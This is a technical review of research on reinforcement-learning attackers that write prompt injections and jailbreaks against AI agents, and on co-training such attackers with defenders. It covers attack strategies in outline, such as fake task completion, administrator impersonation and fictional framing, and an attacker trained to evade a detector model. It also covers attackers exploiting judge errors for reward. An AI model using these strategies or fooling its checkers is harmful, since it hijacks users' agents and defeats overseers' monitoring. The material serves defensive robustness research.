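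PISmith's lead almost disappears on InjecAgent, where it succeeded on 99% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B and RL-Hammer on 98%. On AgentDojo it was well ahead of the fixed templates, but Yin and colleagues did not run RL-Hammer there. Against GPT-5 nano it reached 24% with one attempt and 38% within ten. When they added longer tasks from another agent benchmark to the training data, those figures rose to 52% and 75%. Narrow training data had been holding the attacker back, so the earlier, lower figures would have overstated how safe GPT-5 nano was. (Part of the test came from the same office tasks that the attacker had trained on.)

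The prompt also contributed to the attacker's success. For the text benchmarks and InjecAgent, Yin and colleagues told the attacker to claim that facts relevant to the user's request had recently changed, and that the attacker's task was now a necessary step. They gave RL-Hammer the same prompt, so the comparison was fair, but a person had supplied the main idea. Developers use these attacks to make agents more robust, and a higher success rate doesn't guarantee that. In experiments by He and colleagues, agents trained on PISmith's attacks were less robust than agents trained on RL-Hammer's, although PISmith had succeeded more often.

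### Whether to hold the attacker back

GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a copy of the attacker from before training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. Yin and colleagues split it into two parts:

KL(attacker, reference) = −H(attacker) + H(attacker, reference)

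H(attacker) is the attacker's entropy. H(attacker, reference) is the cross-entropy, which is large when the attacker writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The attacker is trained to keep the penalty small, which it can do by raising its entropy, so that its output stays varied, or by lowering the cross-entropy, so that it writes what the reference model would have written.

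In PISmith, Yin and colleagues drop the cross-entropy term, which pulls the attacker toward its reference model, and keep the entropy term, which encourages varied outputs. In ordinary training, the reference is a well-behaved model, and staying near it prevents damage. An attacker's reference is a general-purpose model that has not learned effective attacks, so staying near it hinders training.

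Wen and colleagues' results support the premise. Before training, their attacker's rewritten injections worked on Llama-3.1-8B 25% of the time, compared with 31% for the unedited goals, so the reference model was a poor guide. They also tried several penalty strengths, and even a small penalty visibly lowered the attacker's reward. RL-Hammer uses neither the penalty nor an entropy bonus.

AutoInject keeps the penalty, which Chen and colleagues say stabilizes training. They cut it to a tenth for two small open models to encourage more exploration, which partly supports Yin and colleagues' point. Keeping the penalty may also hurt AutoInject less, since a fixed template already contains most of its attack and the model only has to write a short ending.

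On this evidence, removing the KL penalty looks right for an attacker that has to write a whole injection against a hardened target. It's less clear that the imitation term alone causes the harm, because Yin and colleagues don't report a run that combines their entropy bonus with a weak penalty. The KL penalty also normally discourages a model from drifting into strange outputs that happen to score well, so an attacker trained without it is freer to exploit mistakes in the checker.

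### OpenAI's reasons for choosing reinforcement learning

One of OpenAI's three reasons for training its Atlas attacker this way is that realistic attacks, such as a bank transfer, take many steps, and whether they worked is clear only at the end. Reinforcement learning can use a reward that arrives late, and gradient-based methods generally can't. But OpenAI also calls reinforcement learning well suited to sparse rewards, which is too generous. Plain GRPO made almost no progress against defended models, and every method above needed help to learn from rare successes. Longer tasks make this harder. PISmith's single-attempt success rate against GPT-5 nano was 95% on InjecAgent's one-step decisions and 24% on AgentDojo before the extra training data. The Atlas attacker may avoid some of the difficulty, because its revisions in the simulator should leave fewer groups in which every attempt fails.

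OpenAI also wants its attacker to benefit from progress in frontier models, since a model that reasons and plans better should attack better. Yin and colleagues expect the same but have not tested it. This is reasonable, but a better model also helps an attacker that is prompted rather than trained. Chen and colleagues suspect that the evolutionary search in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which repeatedly rewrites and selects injections without training a model, succeeded partly because a strong model did the rewriting. The expected benefit is therefore a good reason to use a strong model, but it does little to justify training one. A developer that does train an attacker can conveniently initialize it from the agent's own weights, as He and colleagues note.

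The last reason is that reinforcement learning makes good use of large amounts of computing power and resembles the way human attackers adapt. The first claim has the best support. Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with their own version of the evolutionary search, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and 260 attempts for each. The two performed about equally against small open models. Against GPT-5 nano on the banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded 36.6% of the time and the search 13.9%. Such a small model probably handicaps the search, which can't improve it, so the gap might be smaller with a better model.

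Training also saves queries because the attacker is trained once and then used on many cases. To attack 1,700 test cases, PISmith used 15,000 queries to the target for training and 17,000 for testing. Three search methods that start again on each case used between 74,460 and 194,140 queries and succeeded less often. The difference is important for a developer who needs thousands of injections to train an agent.

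GRPO only loosely resembles how human attackers learn, since a person can learn from one failure by reading what the agent did. GRPO uses thousands of scored runs to change how likely the attacker is to generate whole injections. The Atlas attacker's revisions in the simulator are much closer to what people do.

### When the checker is wrong

The attacker learns whatever earns reward, so it can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Sparse reward makes this worse. As the agent resists more attacks, the checker's errors account for a larger share of the rewarded injections. If real attacks succeed once in a thousand tries and the checker wrongly passes one failed injection in a hundred, about ten of every eleven rewarded injections are mistakes. When such a mistake is the only rewarded injection in a group of eight, plain GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, and PISmith's multiplier would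 raise that to +10.6.

Language model judges are the most likely source of such errors. For the text benchmarks, Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether the response followed the main intent of the injected instruction, even if it missed some details. A summary that warned the reader about an advertisement planted in the page might pass. The attacker would then learn to write text that models tend to quote, even if they don't obey it. AgentDojo's program code is harder to fool, but it can test only the conditions written into it.

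Ambiguous tasks cause problems even when the checker works as designed. If a user asks an agent to deal with the requests in an email, and an attacker adds another request to that email, an agent that carries it out has arguably done what the user asked. A checker that tests only whether the attacker's goal was met would score the run as a hijacking. The attacker would learn to add plausible items to lists, and an agent trained on the result might learn to ignore work that its user had really delegated. OpenAI advises Atlas users to avoid instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" because they give hidden text more room to influence the agent. GPT-Red exploited a similar ambiguity with its request for a reply in Chinese, which technically broke a rule about symbols.

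The best measurements of this behaviour come from experiments that added extra rewards to the success score. Wen and colleagues wanted their attacker to put each injection between special markers, because otherwise it sometimes produced endless, repetitive text. When they gave a small separate reward for correct formatting, the attacker learned to format correctly but largely stopped attempting attacks. They fixed this by rewarding the attacker only when the injection was both correctly formatted and successful. Rewards for variety failed in a similar way, because the attacker changed its wording but kept its strategy.

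An attacker can also learn to fool a language model judge. In another experiment by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, acting as a detector, flagged 85% of RL-Hammer's injections. After they rewarded the attacker for escaping detection, the detector flagged none of the new injections, 97% of which still worked. They trained the attacker to evade this judge on purpose, but training will also push an attacker to fool any other judge whose verdict determines its reward.

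AutoInject's comparison score carries this risk too, since it measures how GPT-4o-mini rates an injection, not how the agent responds to it. At the starting weights, a failed injection with a high comparison score can receive a reward of up to 1.1 if the agent finishes the user's task, while a successful one with a low score can receive as little as 0.7 if the agent doesn't. Those weights apply only to the first tenth of the attempts, which limits the effect on training.

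Checker errors do more harm to a developer than to a researcher who only wants to measure attacks. He et al. explain that researchers studying attacks usually keep the final attacker and discard the injections it wrote during training, whereas a developer collects every successful injection from the whole run and trains the agent on them. That training data will include injections the checker wrongly counted as successful, unless the developer reruns them under a stricter check first.

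## Training attacker and agent together

RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith train attackers against targets whose weights stay fixed. If a developer then trains the agent on the resulting injections, many of them stop working, and the attacker generates few new kinds until it is trained again. Researchers use the terms adversarial training, co-evolution and self-play for several ways of handling this, which differ in how much compute they need and what the agent learns.

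### Four arrangements

Collecting attacks only once takes the least compute. The developer trains an attacker against a frozen agent, keeps the injections that worked and retrains the agent on them. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence called RETA that works this way. The attacker is never run against the retrained agent, so this method can't find weaknesses that remain or appear after retraining.

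A developer can also repeat the process in rounds, attacking the retrained agent and training it again on the attacks that still succeed. *CoDeL* (2026) describes such a system, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for injections and mixes attacked and clean examples in each round's training data.

With alternating updates, both models keep learning within one training process. AdvSim2Real runs three cycles, each of which trains the attacker against the current agent and then trains the agent on the updated attacker's injections. The attacker keeps its weights between cycles. With so few cycles, this method differs only in degree from training in repeated rounds. Other systems update both models after every batch of runs.

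In the most elaborate arrangement, the developer saves old versions of the attacker, the agent or both, and trains each model against past opponents as well as current ones. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, which keeps old attackers. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system of the same name that keeps old versions of both models. Running so many models takes a lot of hardware. CoER's co-training used 56 GPUs, 40 of them only to generate training runs.

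Most of this work concerns injections in web pages or tool outputs, but it is expanding to other kinds of attack. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a tool-using agent together across several types of attack.

### Two objectives that don't quite cancel

Call the attacker's weights φ, the agent's weights θ, and a complete run τ. A run includes the user's task, the injections and everything the agent does. The two models have separate objectives:

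Attacker: choose φ to maximize E[R_attacker(τ)]

Agent: choose θ to maximize E[R_agent(τ)]

E stands for the average over many runs. Both averages depend on both sets of weights, so each model's best strategy changes whenever the other one learns. If the agent's reward were always the exact negative of the attacker's, the game would be zero-sum, and the two lines would reduce to one:

min over θ, max over φ, of E[R_attacker(τ)]

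An agent could win that game by doing nothing, because an agent that never clicks or types can't carry out an injected task. Developers therefore also reward the agent for finishing the user's task, and the two rewards stop cancelling. ARLAS, in which the attacker tries to make a web agent leak the user's private details, has these final rewards:

| How the run ends | Attacker | Agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
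| The agent leaks the user's details | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The agent finishes the task without leaking | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps without leaking | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The last row shows that this game isn't quite zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that. Zhang and colleagues call CoER's game general-sum for the same reason. When an attack fails, their attacker gets the same reward whether or not the agent finished its task, while the agent's reward depends on whether it finished.

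The distinction affects what training could guarantee, even in theory. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a zero-sum game, this means no other attacker could push the agent's reward lower. With rewards like CoER's, no other attacker of the same kind could hijack the agent more often, but one that aimed only to stop the agent from working might do more damage. Training language models is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so these guarantees are at best a guide to designing rewards.

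AdvSim2Real trains the agent against an attacker that earns reward when the agent fails the user's task, whether or not the agent does anything else for the attacker. An unreliable agent would fail some tasks anyway, and the attacker would be rewarded for failures it didn't cause. Hashmi and colleagues therefore take a run that succeeded without an injection, replay it to the step the attacker chose, insert the injection and let the agent continue. The attacker earns reward only if the run now fails.

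### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

OpenAI describes a "rapid response loop" for hardening Atlas. When its attacker finds a new class of successful injections, the company trains an updated agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. It then releases the updated agent. OpenAI had already released one agent trained this way to all Atlas users by the time of its December 2025 post.

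OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve defenses outside the model, namely its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and the safeguards in the surrounding system. It can also take techniques that outsiders are using against its products and imitate them inside the loop, which gives the agent practice against attacks that OpenAI's attacker model might not generate on its own.

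OpenAI's post suggests that training happens in repeated rounds, since the steps it lists are discovery, retraining and release. OpenAI also writes that it trains agents "continuously", which could mean that both models learn at once, but the post doesn't mention simultaneous updates or a pool of past opponents. Nor does it specify whether the attacker is trained further against each new checkpoint.

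Prioritizing attacks that currently succeed uses compute well, because an agent learns little from an injection it already resists every time. But the agent can lose that resistance while it trains on something else. OpenAI doesn't say whether it keeps older attacks in the training data to prevent this.

### GPT-Red's self-play algorithm

OpenAI's later system does update both sides in the same process. Wallace and colleagues start with an attacker and a group of defenders, all initialized from models that already reason well. Each iteration then has seven steps:

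1. The software picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually a tool response, and a goal such as posting a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries versions of it on the defender and submits one.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the attack and the environment are legitimate. An invalid attack earns zero.
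5. The software inserts the attack into the defender's run, and the defender continues from that point.
6. Graders check whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models on the resulting runs and rewards.

Because the software discards the trial queries, the defender trains only on the polished attacks the attacker chose to submit, not on the weak drafts that came before them.

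Wallace and colleagues built most of the environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. They interrupt a run and let the attacker edit something the defender is about to read. This gives the defender practice at resisting injections during the kinds of work it will do after release, and the supply of environments grows as OpenAI adds other training tasks. But they acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training in environments with images, so the system offers weaker evidence about browser agents that work from screenshots.

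OpenAI trained GPT-Red at a far larger scale than any other attacker in this research. It started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production GPT-5 model. The largest academic attacker described above has 8 billion parameters. OpenAI doesn't give the absolute amount of compute but calls the run the largest published one for safety. It also mixed in some of its standard training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions, working interactively and being honest.

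The defenders included past models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders in general as learning alongside the attacker, but they don't specify which past models did so and which stayed frozen. One reason to use several defenders is that an attacker facing only one tends to settle on a narrow class of attacks.

GPT-5.6, the production model that OpenAI wanted to harden, does not seem to have taken part in the self-play. OpenAI generated injections with GPT-Red and added them to GPT-5.6's own reinforcement learning. It had done the same with less capable versions of the attacker for each production model since GPT-5.2. Self-play trained the attacker, and the production models improved in rounds, about one per release.

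### What happened during self-play

Wallace and colleagues used smaller, controlled experiments to study how the two models change. The tasks were the same kind of conversations they had used to compare sequential and independent attempts, with no browser. The attacker began as an internal model without the usual refusal training, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5-series models.

The attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another that worked. Plain attempts to override the system message appeared early, while more elaborate attacks, such as text imitating the defender's reasoning, appeared only later in training.

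A success rate during co-training is hard to interpret because both models are changing. If it stays flat, neither may be learning, or both may be improving at the same pace. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested saved attackers against saved defenders from different points in training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking defenders from any stage, so the attacker had gained general skill and kept it. Attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained on.

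Self-play also helped the defender. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, the same kind of model with a tool for querying the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. On held-out tests of resistance to direct injections, the defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

This is good evidence that a trained attacker is more useful than a prompted one. It's weaker evidence for training both models together, because neither of the frozen attackers had been trained to attack. A fairer test would be to train an attacker first, freeze it, train a defender against it, and compare that defender with one from self-play that used the same amount of compute. If the defender trained against the frozen attacker did nearly as well, developers could avoid much of the complexity of co-training.

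### Cycling

When the attacker's success rate drops, the defender may be steadily becoming resistant to more strategies, or it may be forgetting old defences as it learns new ones. In the second case, which researchers call cycling, the attacker can succeed again by returning to strategies that worked before.

Suppose an attacker has two strategies. Strategy A claims that the user's task is already finished, and strategy B impersonates a site administrator. Both start out working 60% of the time. In each round, the attacker uses whichever works better, and the agent trains only on that one. These invented numbers show what could happen:

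| Round | Strategy the agent trains on | Success of A afterwards | Success of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | B | 45% | 5% |
| 3 | A | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | B | 45% | 5% |

After every round, an attacker who can choose between the strategies would succeed at least 45% of the time. The current attack's success rate is down to 5% by then, so a developer who checks only that number will think training is going very well. More rounds don't help, because each one undoes part of the one before.

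Training against a pool of past attackers breaks the cycle. If the developer keeps the attacker from round 1, the agent still meets strategy A while it learns to resist B, and it loses reward if it stops resisting A. Each strategy might end up succeeding 10% of the time. That is slightly worse against the newest attack than training without the pool, but far better against an attacker who can choose between A and B.

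The drawback is that training against old attackers leaves less time for new ones. ARLAS picks the agent's opponent uniformly at random from all saved attackers. After 15 versions, the agent would meet the newest in only about one run in 15, although that attacker is the most likely to expose a current weakness. The attacker, by contrast, always trains against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of repeating attacks that work only on older versions of the agent.

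Developers can also store old attacks instead of old attackers, as AdvSim2Real does. This avoids running extra models, but each stored attack was written for one task, while a stored attacker can write a new injection for any task. AdvSim2Real's agent had 4 billion parameters and trained in a simulated web, where a language model generates the page that follows each click. On 150 form-filling tasks with at most one injection per run, the agent's completion rate against the attackers used in training rose from 48.1% to 57.5%. Against Kimi-K3, a much stronger model not used in training, it rose from 23.0% to 30.7%.

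Those figures measure how often the agent completed its tasks, not how often it obeyed the attacker. They also depend on the agent's general competence. An initial stage of training without attacks had already raised completion under the training attackers to about 54%. But adversarial training can apparently produce a similar gain by itself, because when an agent skipped the initial stage, its final completion rate under attack was only 0.44 points lower.

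### ARLAS, tested on text-based web pages

ARLAS trains browser agents in BrowserGym. The agent receives each page as structured text and has up to five steps to finish its task. Its prompt contains invented personal details, such as a password. At every step, the attacker writes an injection, and the software inserts it at a random line of the page. A program then checks whether the agent's actions contain any of the personal details.

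The untrained models rarely succeeded as attackers or as agents, so reinforcement learning would have given them few rewards to learn from. Wang and colleagues first had larger models play both roles for 10,000 runs, then trained the smaller models to imitate the successful runs. They then trained the smaller models with reinforcement learning, using GRPO.

For Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the share of runs in which the agent leaked personal details on unseen tasks was as follows:

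| Attacker | Untrained agent | Agent after imitation | After 5 iterations | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 16% | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| After 5 iterations | 29% | 30% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| After 10 | 44% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| After 15 | 55% | 53% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

The leak rate falls along each row, where the attacker is fixed and the agent gets more training, and rises along each column, where the agent is fixed and the attacker gets more training. When both come from the same stage, the rate climbs from 22% to 37% because the attacker improved faster than the agent. The training curve alone could make this look like failure, even though the agent was improving. An agent that leaks private details in more than a third of runs is still nowhere near safe to use.

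An agent trained without the pool, always against the newest attacker, leaked in 41% of runs against ARLAS's final attacker, compared with 34% for the agent trained with the pool. An agent trained against a prompted attacker that evolved its injections leaked in 39%. The pool seems to help, although the test somewhat favours ARLAS's agent, which had trained against earlier versions of the final attacker.

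Results elsewhere are weaker. On AgentDojo, training reduced the success rate of attacks against Gemma from 6.3% to 5.4%, while the rate was 6.6% for the version trained without the pool. SPAG, a method that Wang and colleagues adapted from text games, also reached 5.4% without a pool, although they conclude that the pool is critical to robustness. The agents completed only about a quarter of AgentDojo's tasks, so their limited ability probably explains part of these low rates.

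Co-training didn't make the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent more secure against the final, strongest attacker, which got the untrained agent to leak in 12% of runs and the fully trained one in 17%. Wang and colleagues point out that Qwen3 was hard to attack to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Even so, the result shows that training against a stronger attacker doesn't guarantee a more secure agent.

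### CoER, with past opponents on both sides

CoER trains tool-calling agents in seven simulated domains, including banking, shopping and office work. The attacker and agent both start from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. The attacker can plant several injections during one run and revise later ones after seeing what the agent did, but it can't read the agent's private reasoning.

Training has three stages. First, the attacker learns to imitate successful attacks written by stronger models. The attacker and agent then train together by reinforcement learning. Finally, two stronger models act as agents while CoER's saved attackers try to hijack them, and the smaller agent learns to copy 5,760 of their runs. All of these runs finished the task safely, and most include an injection.

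During co-training, 40% of attacked runs pair the current attacker with the current agent, 25% pair a past attacker with the current agent, 25% pair the current attacker with a past agent, and 10% use fixed templates. Past models don't learn from these runs. The current attacker is therefore used in just over half of the attacked runs the current agent learns from, a much larger share than late in ARLAS's training.

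Zhang and colleagues ran each agent three times on the same 1,187 cases, with the same frozen attacker throughout, and averaged the results. Safe completion means that the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed:

| Agent | Attack success rate | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training with current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
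| Co-training with past opponents on both sides | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation of stronger models | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Co-training helped, but attackers could still hijack the agent about a quarter of the time. Adding past opponents lowered the attack success rate by only 2.3 points, which could be chance because each version was trained only once. Past opponents had a larger effect on the attacker. Against the untrained agent, the attacker succeeded in 57% of eligible runs when trained without past opponents, 63% when it also trained against past agents, and 66% when both the attacker and the agent trained against past opponents.

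The large improvement came from imitating more capable models, and a further experiment shows how much of it depended on co-training. When the untrained agent imitated runs collected under fixed templates, its attack success rate was 15.0%, already lower than co-training achieved without imitation. With runs collected under CoER's attackers, the rate fell to 6.0%. When the co-trained agent imitated these runs, the rate was 9.0% with the template runs and 0.25% with the CoER runs. Co-training therefore contributed both a better starting point and more useful attacks, but the agent also needed to see how a more capable model handles an injection. GLM-5.2, one of the models it imitated, had an attack success rate of only 0.4% on the same cases.

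The 0.2% success rate also depends on the attacker. The test attacker came from the same training process that supplied the attacks for the imitation stage. With eight attempts per case from four saved attackers, the success rate rose to 5.0%. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each one once. Its attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time against the untrained agent, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after imitation. Co-training accounted for nearly all of the improvement against this unfamiliar attacker.

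Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished agent and gave one of their attackers more training against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%, which they present as further evidence of robustness. But the rate began at 0.36%, so almost every attack received only the minimum reward, and plain reinforcement learning makes little progress when successes are that rare. The test would be more convincing with an attacker designed for sparse rewards, such as PISmith, or one that started from a different model.

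## Why attackers narrow to a few strategies

An agent can only practise resisting the strategies its attacker uses. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to use fewer strategies as training continues, which researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse. A developer can easily overlook this collapse because the attacker's success rate usually keeps rising and its attacks keep looking different from one another.

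### Wording, strategy and goal

Suppose an attacker model plants one injection in a hotel review and another in an invoice written in German. The first contains a statement that the booking has gone through, followed by an instruction to forward the guest's passport details. The second contains a statement that the accounts balance, followed by an instruction to make a payment. The injections share no words and have different goals, but both use the same trick of claiming that the user's task is over so that the agent will accept another. An agent that checks for itself whether the task is finished could resist both.

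Suppose the attacker changes the opening of the review so that it seems to come from the site's administrator. The strategy is different, though the goal and most of the words stay the same. An agent that has only learned to check whether its task is finished might obey this version.

An agent in training needs varied strategies more than varied goals or wording, but strategy is the hardest of the three to vary. The developer usually supplies the goals. RL-Hammer and PISmith write an injection for each goal they are given, so a training set with hundreds of goals yields injections with hundreds of goals even if the attacker has only one strategy. Wording is also easy to vary, because a language model that samples its words at random rarely writes the same message twice. He and colleagues point out that details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate any comparison of whole injections,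 so a collection can look varied even when its strategies are not.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measures count shared phrases. Self-BLEU, for example, scores how many short word sequences an attack shares with the attacker's other attacks. It would rate the review and the invoice as completely different.

Embedding distance compares meaning instead. An encoder model converts each attack into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between vectors u and v is:

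distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way. This measure detects many paraphrases, but subject and length also affect it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that length affected the distance even before training. The longest third of attack pairs were about 0.20 apart on average, while the shortest third were about 0.25 apart. An attacker that merely started writing longer messages would therefore seem to lose variety.

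Tava's main measure, attack diversity retention, compares a trained attacker with the same model before training:

retention = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

Here d_b is the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same goal b, and the sums run over all test goals. With eight attacks per goal, each d_b averages up to 28 pairs. A retention of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Because the measure compares only attacks with the same goal, a long list of goals can't inflate it.

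Retention still has the faults of embedding distance, and it describes the attacker at only one point in training. An attacker that used one strategy in the first half of training and another in the second would score low in both halves, even though its whole output would contain both strategies.

The explainability score in PIPETTE measures strategy more directly. He and colleagues adapted it from earlier research on jailbreaks, and they calculate it in five steps:

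1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. An embedding model converts each explanation into a vector.
3. An algorithm finds a small set of vectors, called a dictionary, that can be combined to approximate all the explanations.
4. A language model writes a name and description for each dictionary entry, and the software merges near-duplicates.
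5. For a new injection, the software finds the few entries that best approximate its explanation. A language model then grades from 1 to 5 how fully those entries account for the way the injection works.

The third step is an optimization problem:

minimize over D and Γ: ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X holds the explanation vectors, D is the dictionary, and Γ holds the amount each dictionary entry contributes to each explanation. The first term penalizes poor approximations. The second, weighted by α, pushes most of the numbers in Γ to zero, so each explanation uses only a few entries. This lets the dictionary handle an injection that combines two tricks, which a search for the single closest match would get wrong.

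He and colleagues rescale the grade from 0 to 1. A familiar strategy in new words should score near 1, and a new strategy near 0. To measure the range of strategies an attacker has found, they build a dictionary from everything it has written so far and use it to score attacks from another source. A high score means the attacker had already found the strategies those attacks use.

Language models write the explanations and assign the grades, so the score depends on what they count as a strategy. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the grader against human labels.

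### How rewarding success narrows an attacker

An idealized example shows why narrowing is likely. An attacker starts out using strategies A and B equally often. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. After each round, the attacker discards its failures and draws the next round's attacks at random from its successes, so A's share after n rounds is:

share of A = 0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ)

| Rounds | Share of A | Share of B | Overall success rate |
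|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

The attacker nearly stops using B, and its success rate rises by almost ten percentage points. This is an improvement for someone who only wants to break into the agent, but it is worse for a developer, because B still works 40% of the time and the agent now gets almost no practice against it.

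GRPO adjusts probabilities instead of resampling, but it shifts the mix of attacks in the same direction. When A makes up 12% of a large group of attacks, its average advantage is about +0.36 and B's is about −0.05. When A makes up 88%, its average advantage is only +0.05 and B's is −0.36. Training therefore starts by reinforcing A, the better strategy, and ends mainly by suppressing B.

The example assumes that success rates never change and that A is better for every goal. If B worked better for some goals, the attacker could learn to use each strategy where it succeeds, since GRPO compares injections written for the same goal. A defender that learned to resist A would remove A's lead. But an attacker may get better at whichever strategy it uses most, which would speed up the narrowing.

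### Collapse in AdvGRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) reported this kind of collapse in AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains an attacker and a defender with GRPO. The attacks are jailbreaks, and the defender is a chat model.

The attacker receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt, and GPT-4.1 judges the defender's answer. It gives marks out of ten for how well the answer fits the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attacker's main reward is:

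reward = a × (c + d) / 200

An answer unrelated to the goal earns zero, however harmful or detailed it is. A second reward depends on whether the attacker's prompt is faithful to the goal and coherent. AdvGRPO standardizes each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that a reward with little variation still affects training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone for 200 steps, because a defender learns to deflect weak attacks faster than an untrained attacker finds strong ones. The attacker and defender then take turns training, switching every ten steps, for up to 500 steps. Half of the defender's training prompts are harmless, so it can't earn full reward by refusing everything.

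Training made the attackers much more successful. With a single prompt against GPT-4.1, an attacker with 14 billion parameters increased its success rate on held-out goals from 23% to 79%. But the attackers also settled on a few ways of framing the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may be why their defender remained weak against unfamiliar jailbreaks.

They then tried two methods that keep the attacker's choice of tokens varied. One was PISmith's entropy bonus, which they applied only to the first five tokens of each attack because they expected the opening to determine the strategy. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales the training signal so that updates leave entropy roughly unchanged overall. They trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks for each test goal:

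| | Neither method | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO barely changed the attacks. The entropy bonus made them somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten points, and a slightly stronger bonus made the attacker produce incoherent text. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that attackers trained with OPEFO or with neither method nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The attacker trained with the entropy bonus also used documentaries, training courses and consultancy work, but still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

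Bullwinkel and colleagues count the crime novel and the training course as variations on one strategy, but other researchers might divide strategies more finely and separate fiction from professional pretexts. A defender that has learned to resist fictional framing might well still be vulnerable to the training course, so the entropy bonus may have been more useful than Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest.

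The comparison also leaves out the untrained attacker, so it shows that neither method made much difference, but not how much variety the attacker had lost during training.

### Tava's three runs

Tava's first study provides that baseline. It was designed to reproduce the collapse, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker and Phi-4-mini, a small open model, as the defender. In each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for success, as judged by a classifier. The defender was updated once after every two attacker updates, and each run lasted 24 attacker updates.

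| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention with attack length matched | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, final check | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Most common strategy's share of successes, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Tava measured success against the original, untrained defender, so the defender's progress doesn't affect those rows. All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread while becoming far more successful.

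Longer attacks account for part of the loss. Average length roughly doubled in two of the runs, and comparing only attacks of similar length raises measured retention by 0.07 to 0.09. But in Run 2 the attacks grew by just 16%, and the attacker narrowed as much as in the other two.

The last row of the table suggests that retention can fall without a matching drop in the number of strategies. Tava's software sorted successful attacks into seven families by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, was the largest family at the end of every run. Across the three runs, its share of successes rose from 14% over the first three updates to 63% over the last three. Runs 1 and 3 had the same retention, but Run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in hypothetical framing, while Run 3's were spread fairly evenly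 over four families. Attacks can evidently become more alike within each family while the mix of families stays broad, so a developer can't tell from a retention of 0.63 how many strategies are left.

The attackers became more varied early in training before they narrowed. Retention rose to 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and to 1.66 after two updates in Run 2. A developer who measured variety only at the start of training could conclude that training was increasing it. Tava had planned checks after 8, 16 and 24 attacker updates, with a threshold of 0.75, and no run met the threshold with statistical confidence until the check after 24 updates.

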